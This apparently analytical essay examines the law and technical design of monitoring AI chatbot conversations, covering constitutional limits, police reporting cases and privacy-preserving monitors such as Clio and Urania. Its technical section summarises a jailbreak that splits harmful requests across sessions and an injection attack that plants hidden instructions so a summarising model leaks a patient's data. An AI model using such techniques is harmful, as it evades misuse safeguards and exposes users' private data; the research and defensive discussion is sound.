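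Court decisions on AI chats have mostly concerned questions other than the Fourth Amendment. In February 2026, a federal court in New York ruled that Bradley Heppner, who was charged with securities fraud, could not withhold from prosecutors the defence notes he had drafted with Claude (Arshad (2026), in *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court*). That dispute was about the privilege that keeps legal advice confidential, so police may still need a warrant to obtain a chat that the privilege doesn't cover.

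Few cases are known. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) cites a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to authorities in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier.

Account details have much less protection than chats. In Rosenow's case, the Ninth Circuit found no reasonable expectation of privacy in basic subscriber and login data. It also held that the FBI could ask Yahoo to preserve his messages while seeking legal authority to read them.

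### Can the law make AI companies keep records?

A government could require AI companies to keep records in case investigators need them later, without requiring the companies to scan. The main precedent is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which required banks to record their customers' identities and transactions and to report large cash transactions. The Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). According to de Mello Barreto, it mattered that the government could not see the records without legal process, that the duties covered particular kinds of transactions, and that the records were clearly connected to law enforcement.

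Two of the six justices in the majority warned that a broader reporting duty could go too far, because financial transactions can reveal a person's activities and beliefs. Chats reveal these directly. A law requiring companies to keep every conversation would also create a complete record that officials can search after the fact, which worried the Court in *Chatrie*. Still, the search in that case took place when the police obtained the data, not when Google stored it. A duty to store chats might therefore be constitutional in the US if the police needed a warrant to read them, though that safeguard would not be enough to make the duty lawful in the EU.

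*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) limits how the government may inspect records it requires businesses to keep. Los Angeles made hotels keep guest details for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule because hotels could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they complied. It did not question the duty to keep the records. The ruling protected the hotels, not their guests, so an AI company could use it to resist on-demand inspections, but users would have to rely on *Chatrie*.

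The safest mandate would cover account identities, the times of safety flags and the actions the company took. For scheming detection, it could require logs of an agent's tool calls but not the text of the letters the agent read. A duty to keep full conversations would be much riskier.

### Wiretap law and private lawsuits

Voluntary monitoring falls outside the Fourth Amendment but is still subject to eavesdropping statutes. The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting communications in transit, and it applies to private companies as well as the police. It allows interception by a party to the communication, or with one party's consent, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. When someone talks to a standalone chatbot, the AI company can argue that it is the other party.

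The consent rule also makes the mailbox agent much easier to defend in the US than in Europe, because under the federal Act the company that owns the mailbox can consent for itself without its correspondents' agreement.

Another exception lets a communications provider intercept messages when this is a necessary part of providing the service or protects the provider's rights or property. It would cover monitoring for users who try to hack the provider's systems. It applies less clearly to monitoring the pathogen user, because an epidemic threatens the public rather than the provider's property. The provider could still argue that it cannot offer a safe biology model without checking what people ask. It is also uncertain whether a standalone chatbot counts as a communications service under the Act.

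State laws can be stricter. California requires the consent of all parties before anyone records a confidential conversation, and victims can claim $5,000 per violation. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had called companies such as Verizon sued Google because its AI customer-service software had listened to the calls. A federal judge let the case proceed because Google was capable of using the calls to improve its own AI models, whether or not it did so. By that reasoning, an AI company that monitors another firm's customer-service chatbot is at greater legal risk if it reserves the right to train safety classifiers on the conversations.

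Companies' usual defence is that users agreed to the monitoring. In August 2026, OpenAI argued that a woman suing it over privacy had accepted terms that let it disclose prompts to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026)). In a separate proposed class action, two users allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. De Mello Barreto notes that lawyers often question whether a privacy policy is enough to establish consent. Consent is a particularly weak defence against people who never saw the policy, such as customers whose letters an agent reads.

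### Would monitoring only for catastrophes be constitutional?

In his March 2025 commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, de Mello Barreto suggests how the government could require monitoring without subjecting users to general surveillance. Automated systems would look only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure. Companies could not send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk. After a set period, they would delete the data they had collected unless a warrant required them to keep it. The police could use the results only to prevent catastrophic harm. Independent boards would check that the scheme did not expand, and users could sue over improper access.

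He tests the idea against three considerations from *Carpenter*: how revealing the data are, how much they cover, and whether people can avoid producing them. He thinks the third is the weakest argument for protecting AI chats, because users deliberately type their questions. *Chatrie*, decided 15 months later, strengthens that argument for protection and makes his proposal harder to defend.

The proposal's main difficulty is that even a scan for a narrow target has to process everyone's conversations. *Shultz* provides limited support, since the banks had to record transactions and report those above a fixed amount, but did not have to analyse what customers meant. If a statute ordered the scan, the companies would almost certainly be acting for the government. Gorsuch wrote in *Chatrie*, citing *Skinner*, that the government conducted a search when it compelled Google to look through its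 users' data.

The government could reply that a classifier discarding every harmless result is like a drug-sniffing dog. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a dog's sniff of a car during a lawful traffic stop was not a search, because it reveals only the presence of illegal drugs, in which nobody has a legitimate privacy interest. The comparison works much better for matching uploads against known child abuse images than for the classifier. A question about viral transmission is not contraband, and most of the classifier's flags would expose innocent people's conversations.

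A more promising reply is that preventing an epidemic is a special need, like railway safety. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Court struck down police roadblocks for finding drugs, but said the Constitution would almost certainly allow a suitable roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. De Mello Barreto's limits on police use would help this argument, because they separate the scheme from ordinary crime control. But they do not make the danger imminent, and a permanent scan of hundreds of millions of people is hard to compare to a roadblock.

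His safeguards would therefore make mandatory scanning more likely to survive a court challenge, but wouldn't guarantee it. The best version would require companies to block dangerous answers automatically and send nothing to the police without a warrant or an emergency. Such a requirement would resemble a safety rule for a hazardous product more than a search for suspects. A court might still call it a search, but would have stronger grounds to find it reasonable.

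### Four designs in order of legal risk

The ranking below is an inference from these precedents. It assumes that each law or practice covers chats about biological weapons.

| Design | Constitutional risk | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A company scans voluntarily | Low | Officials direct the search, or the company's only motive is to help the police |
| The law requires reports of what a company finds | Low to moderate | Vague categories, or penalties for failing to find something |
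| The law requires records | Moderate; lower for account data, higher for full chats | Police access without a warrant or prior review |
| The law requires scanning of all chats | High | Automatic reports to the police, or use of the results for ordinary crimes |

Voluntary scanning still carries a substantial risk of lawsuits under state wiretap laws. A federal mandate could remove that risk by overriding those laws, but the override would also make the scanning more likely to count as a government search, because overriding conflicting laws was among the features that turned the railroads' tests into government searches.

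Reporting duties are also easier to challenge for weapons than for child abuse, because a provider may not know whether a biology question is dangerous until it has investigated the person who asked. If a statute punished companies for failing to report users who later proved dangerous, they could protect themselves only by scanning and investigating widely. A defendant could then argue that the law required searches in practice, and the government could no longer reply, as it can under section 2258A, that providers don't have to monitor anyone.

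## When may or must a company report an AI user to the police?

The rules for reporting a threat in a user's chat to the police differ from the rules for searching chats. US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material they find, but leaves most other reports to their judgement. Canadian law also gives companies a choice, and Canada's Parliament is considering new rules, largely because of a mass shooting in British Columbia. EU law requires hosting services to report certain threats to life, but it is unclear how far that duty covers chatbots.

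### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems several times flagged ChatGPT conversations in which a user described scenarios involving gun violence, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. OpenAI's staff debated whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but made no report, because it did not see a credible and imminent plan to harm anyone. On 10 February 2026, the user carried out an attack that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI later found that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban.

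OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for the company's failure to report the account, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots*. The blogger arcanistzed writes in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem* that OpenAI also told the Canadian government it was strengthening its criteria for contacting the police. The new criteria allow for users who seem dangerous but have not mentioned a target, a method and a time. OpenAI said it would report the same account today.

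No one disputes that OpenAI flagged and banned the user without reporting them to the police. Nobody can establish what the police would have done if they had received a report almost eight months before the attack. OpenAI faces lawsuits for not reporting the user, but according to JURIST, it is uncertain whether existing law required the company to do so.

### Arrests in Florida and Israel

*'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case in which a company apparently reported a user to the police. According to the arrest report, a Florida woman told Anthropic's Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had got a new gun. Investigators say that Anthropic's system detected the messages and its human reviewers reported them. Deputies arrested her at home. She is charged with a second-degree felony,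 punishable by up to 15 years in prison (Dellinger, 2026, *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'*).

Court records confirm the charge, but the description of the referral comes from the investigators. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed that description. No one has proven that the woman intended an attack, and the sheriff says she told his office that she uses AI like a "diary".

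That remark could matter in court, because the Florida statute covers threats sent in a way that another person may view. Her lawyers could argue that she was writing to a machine, and prosecutors could reply that Anthropic's staff can read flagged chats. If a court accepted that reply, the company's monitoring would be part of what made her private outburst a crime.

The Israeli police announced a similar arrest on 30 November 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli man indicted after asking AI chatbot how to kill wife* reports that a 41-year-old man from Katzrin allegedly asked a chatbot how to deprive his wife of her freedom without bloodshed, and threatened to shoot her otherwise. He then asked it to delete the conversation. Officers seized a gun he owned legally, and he faces two counts of making threats. His wife told investigators he had also threatened her directly, so the case does not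 rest on the chat alone.

The police have not explained how they learned of the conversation, and press accounts conflict. According to Zman Israel's *הצ'אטבוט שלכם הוא בכלל משת"פ של הרגולטור* (2026), the indictment names Claude, and a report from an AI company led to the arrest. Israelinfo's *Житель Кацрина обсуждал с ChatGPT убийство жены и был арестован* instead names ChatGPT and presumes that OpenAI sent the tip. Neither company is therefore confirmed to have reported the user. The two arrests also do not prove that reporting prevented an attack, since most people who make threats never carry them out.

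### What US and Canadian law permit

The Stored Communications Act generally bars US communications and storage services from handing over the content of users' messages. Its emergency exception, 18 U.S.C. § 2702(b)(8), lets a provider give content to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A parallel exception covers account records. The provider needs no warrant or police request, and it may choose not to use the exception.

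Congress removed the word "immediate" from the description of the danger in 2002, but the provider must still believe that the disclosure cannot wait. The exception easily covers a user who makes a threat and then mentions a new gun. The Tumbler Ridge conversations are a weaker case because OpenAI saw no imminent plan in them. A company that lowers its threshold for contacting the police therefore increases its risk of disclosing conversations that the exception doesn't cover.

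Anthropic's privacy policy, as Constantin quotes it, allows disclosure to prevent serious harm "to any person or to property". That is broader than the emergency exception in § 2702. A threat to burn down an empty warehouse would not normally be an emergency under that section, so the company would need another ground for disclosure, such as the user's consent to its terms.

Read literally, the exception also does not let an American company send the text of a chat straight to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) or the Israeli police, because the Act defines a governmental entity as a US federal, state or local body. The company could warn the FBI, which could alert its foreign counterparts. It could also give foreign police the user's account details itself, because the Act restricts sharing those details only when the recipient is a US authority.

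It is unsettled whether the Act covers standalone chatbots. If it doesn't, the Act does not forbid these disclosures, and companies have even more freedom to report. Outsiders would struggle to check how companies use that freedom. The US attorney general must report to Congress each year on emergency disclosures to the Justice Department, but not on tips to a county sheriff.

Canada's federal privacy law for companies, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), lets a company disclose a user's information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or safety. The company must then inform the user in writing without delay, which could alert a potential attacker. PIPEDA also lets a company approach the police on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to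 a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit. This ground is better suited to threats because it does not require immediate notice to the user, but an unsettling conversation may not provide the necessary evidence of a crime.

### When EU law requires a report

Article 18 of the DSA requires a hosting service to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned when it has information that makes it suspect a past, ongoing or likely crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety. The host must give them all the relevant information it has. If it cannot identify the country with reasonable certainty, it must inform the authorities where it is based or has its legal representative, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

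This duty does not require a host to look for threats. Recital 56 adds that the DSA provides no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes. A company probably does not become "aware" of a threat when a classifier flags a message, because nobody has assessed the message yet. It probably does once a reviewer reads the message and finds it alarming. No court has decided when awareness begins.

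The Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a very large search engine does not trigger Article 18, because that article is one of the DSA's rules for hosts. But the more convincing view is that ChatGPT also hosts the conversations it saves for its users, and if so, Article 18's reporting duty covers those conversations. The duty applies less clearly to temporary chats, and hardly at all to customers with zero data retention.

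Where Article 18 applies, it also makes the report easier to justify under the GDPR. The Court of Justice has doubted that a private company has a legitimate interest in passing data to the police, but a host that must report can rely on its legal obligation instead. That obligation justifies only the report, so the company still needs a separate legal basis for the scan that uncovered the threat.

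### What Bill C-34 would require

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, but it is not law. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that the bill went to the House of Commons heritage committee after a debate in October, and that the committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings. On 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would turn to amendments in the new year. The bill must then pass its remaining stages in the House and go through the Senate.

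It would cover publicly accessible chatbots that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, if they have a minimum number of users, which the government has not set. It would very probably cover ChatGPT and would not cover an agent that only sorts a company's mail.

The Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026) would require chatbot operators to submit a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. Under section 58, the plan would have to describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the operator uses to decide whether to notify the police of a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. If the operator has notified any police force, the plan would also have to give the number of notifications, the forces' names and the circumstances. The section requires operators to disclose their policy on reporting users to the police,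 but an operator could comply by stating that it has none.

The bill does not require operators to report users. Under section 17, the Commission must issue guidelines on when an operator "should" notify the RCMP and what information it should provide. Guidelines are not binding, but a company that ignored them before an attack would be in a weak position in a lawsuit. The guidelines would also take time to appear. Geist quotes the Conservative MP Jacob Mantle telling the House that the government expects to need 12 to 18 months or more to appoint the regulator and issue rules or guidance.

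Section 52 may allow the government to make police reports mandatory by regulation, without a new Act of Parliament. The section requires operators to implement any measures that regulations prescribe for situations in which a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and the government could argue that notifying the police is such a measure. A company could reply that Parliament dealt with police reports in section 17 and chose guidelines instead of a binding duty.

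The table compares the thresholds and applies them to what OpenAI knew in June 2025. The last column is an inference, since no court has ruled on these facts.

| Rule | May or must the company report? | Danger required | The Tumbler Ridge conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency exception | May | An emergency involving danger of death or serious injury | Doubtful, because OpenAI saw no imminent plan |
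| PIPEDA, emergency ground | May, with written notice to the user | An emergency that threatens life, health or safety | Doubtful for the same reason |
| PIPEDA, crime ground | May | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime | Possible, if the text pointed to a planned crime |
| DSA, Article 18 | Must | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | Probably a duty, had the case arisen in the EU |
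| C-34 guidelines | Should, once the Commission has issued them | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury | Probably a recommended report |

The guidelines would set a lower threshold than PIPEDA's crime ground, since suspecting a risk takes less evidence than believing that a crime is about to happen. Because the guidelines would be recommendations, not legal requirements, the company would still need permission under PIPEDA. Unless Parliament aligns the two laws, a company could breach PIPEDA by following the Commission's guidelines.

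### Would the bill make companies monitor chats?

Under section 12, nothing in the proposed Act requires an operator to search proactively for harmful content. The only exception is that regulations may require services to block uploads of child sexual abuse material. On its own, this section rules out an order for general monitoring.

If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves or seriously injure someone, Section 51 requires the chatbot to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. To do this, the chatbot or a classifier running alongside it must check every message for such statements. Section 12 might not prevent this, because "harmful content" is defined as seven categories, and an adult's suicidal thoughts fall into none of them.

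The bill therefore requires automated analysis of all conversations in practice. This monitoring is milder than it may sound, since the model has to process each message anyway to answer it. Section 51 does not require the operator to store the conversation, show it to an employee or tell the police. But the penalties could lead companies to do more than the bill requires. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the maximum fine at 5% of worldwide revenue or 20 million Canadian dollars, whichever is greater.

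The bill also gives chatbot users less protection than people who message each other. Section 11 exempts private messaging on social media from the operators' duties but has no such exemption for chatbots.

The government's argument that the bill respects privacy starts from section 8 of the Canadian Charter. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the Charter Statement tabled on 19 October, lists section 8 among the main rights the bill engages. According to the statement, a law that authorises a search must balance privacy against the state's interest and intrude no more than reasonably necessary. The statement is meant to inform debate and is not a legal opinion that the bill is constitutional.

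On that test, an automatic crisis message is fairly easy to defend because nobody outside the conversation learns anything. A regulation requiring operators to detect violent intentions and report them to the RCMP would be much harder to defend, because the company would be searching private conversations on the state's behalf and the reports could lead to prosecution.

Section 8 could also limit what the police do with a voluntary report. In *R v Cole* (2012), a school technician found nude photographs of a student on a teacher's work laptop, and the school board gave the laptop to the police. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the board could tell the police what it had found but could not consent to a police search on the teacher's behalf. By analogy, an AI company could warn the RCMP about a threat, but officers would normally need a warrant to read the rest of the user's chats.

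### Geist's objection and the case for a duty to report

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected to this kind of regulation before C-34 existed. In early 2026, politicians were considering extending the lapsed Online Harms Act, a bill on social media, to chatbots. Geist pointed out in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way* that the bill had exempted private messages and required no proactive searches, and that the government had relied on both safeguards to defend it under the Charter. He argued that finding dangerous users would almost inevitably mean analysing private exchanges. He saw little difference between typing something into a chatbot and putting it in a search query, text message or email.

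C-34 partly follows his advice. Section 58 makes companies disclose their safety policies, as he wanted, and the ban on requiring proactive searches remains. His objection still applies to section 51, which makes chatbots check private conversations for dangerous intentions. The advocacy group JCCF (2026) also objects that the bill doesn't specify its monitoring and crisis-intervention duties, and considers its limits on privacy unjustified.

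Supporters of a duty to report can answer that the monitoring already happens. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge conversations through its own scanning, without a new law, and its employees knew enough to debate calling the police. A duty that applied only once employees had reached that point would not expose any more chats to reading, and it would stop a company from deciding alone, by its own criteria, whether a Canadian town receives a warning. Geist's comparison with email also has limits, because email companies do not normally have staff reviewing violent messages.

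Professional ethics offers some support for reporting. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. In *Smith v Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to break legal confidentiality because a man accused of assaulting a sex worker had described plans to kill others. The court looked for a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group.

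But a therapist has met the patient and can ask questions, whereas a company's reviewer sees only text from a stranger. *Tarasoff* also shows that a report to the police may not prevent a killing. The therapist told the campus police, who briefly detained the patient but released him because he seemed rational. Two months later, he killed the woman he had talked about.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wants chatbots regulated without delay but warns against putting reporting first, because that approach raises privacy problems and neglects how companies design their products. This objection is strong against a broad duty to report, but weaker against a narrow duty that applies when a trained reviewer has concluded that a specific person or place is in serious and imminent danger.

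### Looking less or reporting too much

Reporting duties give companies a motive to look less closely at what users write, as de Mello Barreto warned. A host could avoid learning of threats it would have to report under Article 18 of the DSA by replacing human reviewers with software that bans accounts automatically, or by deleting chats sooner. The company would then have nothing to report, and the threatened person would be no safer.

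Canada's section 51 makes it harder for a company to stay deliberately ignorant, because a chatbot must detect a conversation about a planned killing in order to interrupt it. An operator could still direct the user to a crisis line and delete the flag before any employee sees it. But companies also look for dangerous users to protect their reputations and to meet their duties under AI safety laws, and few would want to admit after an attack that they had chosen not to know.

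Liability for missed attacks instead encourages companies to report people who are very unlikely to attack anyone. In an invented example, one in 20,000 people who write a certain kind of violent message goes on to attack someone. A company would owe $100 million in damages if it failed to report the attacker, and each report costs it $1,000 in staff time and lost business. Staying silent would cost the company an average of $5,000 per user, so it reports all 20,000 people.

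If a police visit does $50,000 of harm to an innocent person, each report costs about $51,000 in total, roughly ten times the damages it avoids. The company ignores most of this cost because the user bears it. The example assumes that every report about a real attacker prevents the attack, which favours reporting.

JCCF predicts in an Epoch Times op-ed, *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, that unclear duties and large penalties will make companies monitor and report more. C-34 is not in force, so no data yet show this happening under it, but the prediction is plausible, particularly while the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are undecided. A large award against OpenAI could change companies' behaviour in Canada and elsewhere long before the Commission issues its guidelines.

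Together, the two incentives might also lead a company to avoid careful human review, because it creates awareness, while sending the police every message its software rates as extreme. Officers would receive many weak reports, and nobody would have read the surrounding conversation to see whether the user was writing a novel.

A law could reduce both problems by protecting companies that follow a reasonable review process in good faith, whether or not they report. It could also require them to publish the results. Section 58 would reveal how many reports an operator made, but not how many proved groundless. Operators could supply that figure only if the police told them the outcome of each report.

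## How far can technical design reduce what monitoring sees?

A provider can look for misuse without keeping everyone's conversations or letting its staff read them. It can check each conversation as it happens and store only what it flags, keep scores or short-lived records, summarise use across many people, add mathematical privacy guarantees to the summaries, or run the model and the classifier in hardware whose contents its staff cannot read. All five designs make monitoring easier to defend in court, but each hides some kinds of misuse from the provider.

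### Checking conversations in passing

The simplest design runs a classifier while the model is answering and deletes everything the classifier does not flag. A provider using the two-stage system in the earlier hypothetical example would store about 1,000 of its 100 million daily conversations.

The provider then cannot review dangerous chats that the classifier missed and struggles to measure how many there were. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which proposes a way to detect signs of psychological risk in chatbots' replies, recommends testing classifiers on synthetic conversations and outside datasets instead of having staff routinely read real ones. This protects users, but real attackers may write differently from the people in the test data.

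Deleting harmless chats at once fits the data minimisation rule well, but the check itself still interferes with privacy, as the Court of Justice held about the French screening of connection data. In 2018, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court similarly held that using cameras to check passing cars' number plates against police lists affects every driver's rights, even if the computer finds no match and deletes the number immediately. The court allowed such checks only if the police have a sufficiently important reason for them. By analogy, instant deletion makes an AI scan easier to justify, but the scan still needs a justification.

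### Misuse spread over many sessions

An attacker can split a harmful project into steps that look harmless and ask for each in a separate session. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested this on nine AI models with two projects, a phishing kit and a Molotov cocktail. When one prompt contained all the steps, the attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time on average. The rate rose to 26% when the steps came one after another in a single conversation, and to 37.4% when each step went to a fresh session. Splitting the work made little difference with some models, including GPT-5.4.

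A classifier that keeps no data between sessions cannot link these steps. Isak and Dressman argue that storing one running risk score per user does not solve the problem either, because nobody knows in advance which harmless-looking item will matter later, and a user's ordinary activity dilutes the score. Their system records which items on an expert-written list a user has obtained, such as a login page or code for sending emails. It stores a yes or no for each item instead of the conversation, and flags the user once they have obtained a set share of the components of a known attack.

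Such a list reveals much less than a chat history, so it has a stronger case for meeting the data minimisation requirement. But the system never removes an entry. A web developer could collect a login page in March and email code in October for unrelated clients, and appear to be partway through building a phishing kit. Once the chats are deleted, neither the developer nor a regulator can check the entries against them. The provider could let entries expire after, for example, 90 days, which would fit EU storage rules better but would miss anyone who took longer than that.

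The system also assumes that the attacker uses one account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) addresses attacks spread over many accounts. Its monitor groups similar requests from different users and has a language model examine a group when enough weak warning signs accumulate. In simulated traffic, it caught attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor, though the advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. It is also harder to justify legally, because it compares each person's requests with those of strangers and stores suspicious passages from people who may be unconnected.

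### Summaries of what everyone is doing

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. A program groups similar summaries into clusters.
3. It discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations.
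4. Another model gives each remaining cluster a title and a description.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final clusters. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could afford to run it often.

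Clio can reveal misuse that is not visible in any single conversation. It found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no conversation on its own broke Anthropic's rules. It also showed that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful. Finding such errors helps a provider meet its duty to keep personal data accurate and spares innocent users from having their conversations reviewed.

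But the privacy protections prevent Clio from finding a lone attacker. If Clio drops clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, the 10 dangerous ones in the invented example would be lost even if they formed a single cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff link results to accounts. Staff may then read the flagged conversations. This version can lead to a ban, but it is ordinary monitoring of identifiable people, and the provider should not claim that the law treats it as anonymous statistics.

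#### Can the summaries leak?

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that contained synthetic medical chats. The hypothetical attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. The attacker submitted fake chats that resembled the patient's, so that Clio would group them together. Hidden instructions in the fake chats then made the summarising model include the patient's details in its description of the group. The attack revealed the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and its answers were almost always right. It succeeded less often when Clio analysed more chats.

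Anthropic acknowledged the risk and is considering better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it began letting outside researchers study Claude usage through the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and reported that outside auditors had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider attackers who know a study's design and plant chats in advance. Kairouz has an interest in the result because he works at Google and helped design a rival system, but the experiment shows that instructions to a model do not reliably protect privacy.

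The attack matters legally because the GDPR stops applying to data only when nobody can identify a person from it by means they are reasonably likely to use. A summary that reveals one patient's disease to an acquaintance is not anonymous. Even if the summaries are anonymous, the company needs a legal ground for processing the chats used to produce them.

### Formal privacy guarantees

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one conversation, rather than relying on a model to leave out private details. It requires the result to be almost equally likely whether or not the data include that conversation.

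Suppose a company wants to publish how many of last week's conversations concerned a rare disease. The true count is 40 without Anna's conversation and 41 with it. Before publishing, the company adds a random number to the true count. The random number is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, halving at every step.

The company had a one-in-three chance of publishing 41 if the data included Anna's conversation, and a one-in-six chance if it didn't. That makes 41 twice as likely with her conversation as without it, and no figure the company might publish has a higher ratio. A reader who thought there was an even chance that her conversation was included can therefore become at most two-thirds sure that it was.

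The general rule, as Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, state it, is:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here M is the method that produces the result, x and x′ are two datasets that differ by one conversation, and E is any set of possible results. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more noise and stronger privacy protection. In Anna's case e^ε is 2, so ε is about 0.69. The term δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails, and is zero in the example.

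Google's Urania applies this idea to chatbot conversations. It adds noise when it groups conversations into clusters and counts the members of each, then skips small clusters. It also adds noise when it chooses each cluster's keywords from a prepared list. The model that writes the final summary receives only these keywords, so it cannot repeat a patient's history.

This protection removes a lot of detail. At the weakest privacy setting that Liu and colleagues tested, Urania's summaries covered about 72% of the topics found without privacy protection. At the strongest setting, coverage fell to about 8%, and the number of clusters dropped from roughly 3,700 to 300. In one example, a conversation about whether the assistant spoke Russian ended up under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

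Liu and colleagues also tested whether someone could tell from the summaries that a sensitive medical chat was among 100 conversations. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means certainty, the test scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a simplified version of Clio, a small gap. The test used an ε of 21, at which the formula lets the probabilities differ by a factor of more than a billion. Urania may have protected the chat in practice, but differential privacy guarantees almost no protection at that setting. A court should therefore ask for the value of ε before it credits a provider for using differential privacy.

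The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so if Anna had 10 conversations in the data, the factor of two in the example could grow to 2^10, or 1,024. Liu and colleagues leave protection for a user's whole history to future work.

Newer methods preserve more detail. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) turns conversations into a table of synthetic records with similar statistics, which analysts can query without going back to the originals. On a public collection of chatbot conversations, its accuracy on questions with definite answers was on average 12.7 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method. The method still has trouble with long conversations that keep changing topic.

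No such improvement will let a differentially private summary identify the pathogen user. Differential privacy limits how much any one conversation can change the likelihood of a result, so a result that reliably exposed one conversation would break the guarantee. These methods suit questions about patterns, such as how often people ask for dangerous biology help or how often a model refuses. For those questions, courts can point to them as a less intrusive alternative to reading chats, but a company that wants to stop an individual needs a separate system.

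### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that encrypts data even while processing them. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* explains that the operator cannot read the data even with full administrative control of the servers. The user's device can check a cryptographic proof of which software is running inside before it sends a message. This check is called remote attestation. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp work this way.

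The provider can still monitor such a service by placing the classifier inside it. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes a version in which the operator cannot see the prompts but controls which approved software may start. The classifier could then block an answer to the pathogen user and send out only a warning such as "biology, high severity".

If the warning is wrong, however, nobody at the company can open the conversation to check. The user could appeal only by giving up the secrecy the service promised. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, security incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. A new version of the classifier could send out more information than the old one, so somebody independent has to inspect each version.

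*RouteScan* (2026) proposes monitoring a model from outside, by measuring the activity of the chips it runs on. Some models send each piece of text through only a few of their many specialised parts, which leaves traces in that activity. A regulator would look for signs of harmful use in the measurements, without receiving prompts or answers. This reveals far less than a transcript. But if the measurements show that a prompt was harmful, the regulator learns something about its content, and linking them to an account would create personal data about the account holder as a suspect.

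Sealed hardware should count substantially in favor of a monitoring system's legality because it prevents employees from browsing chats and keeps stolen data unreadable. In Europe, it also helps a company show that it considered less intrusive methods. It would not justify a government order to scan every prompt, since the copyright filters that the Court of Justice rejected were also automatic.

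### What providers ask for in exchange for zero data retention

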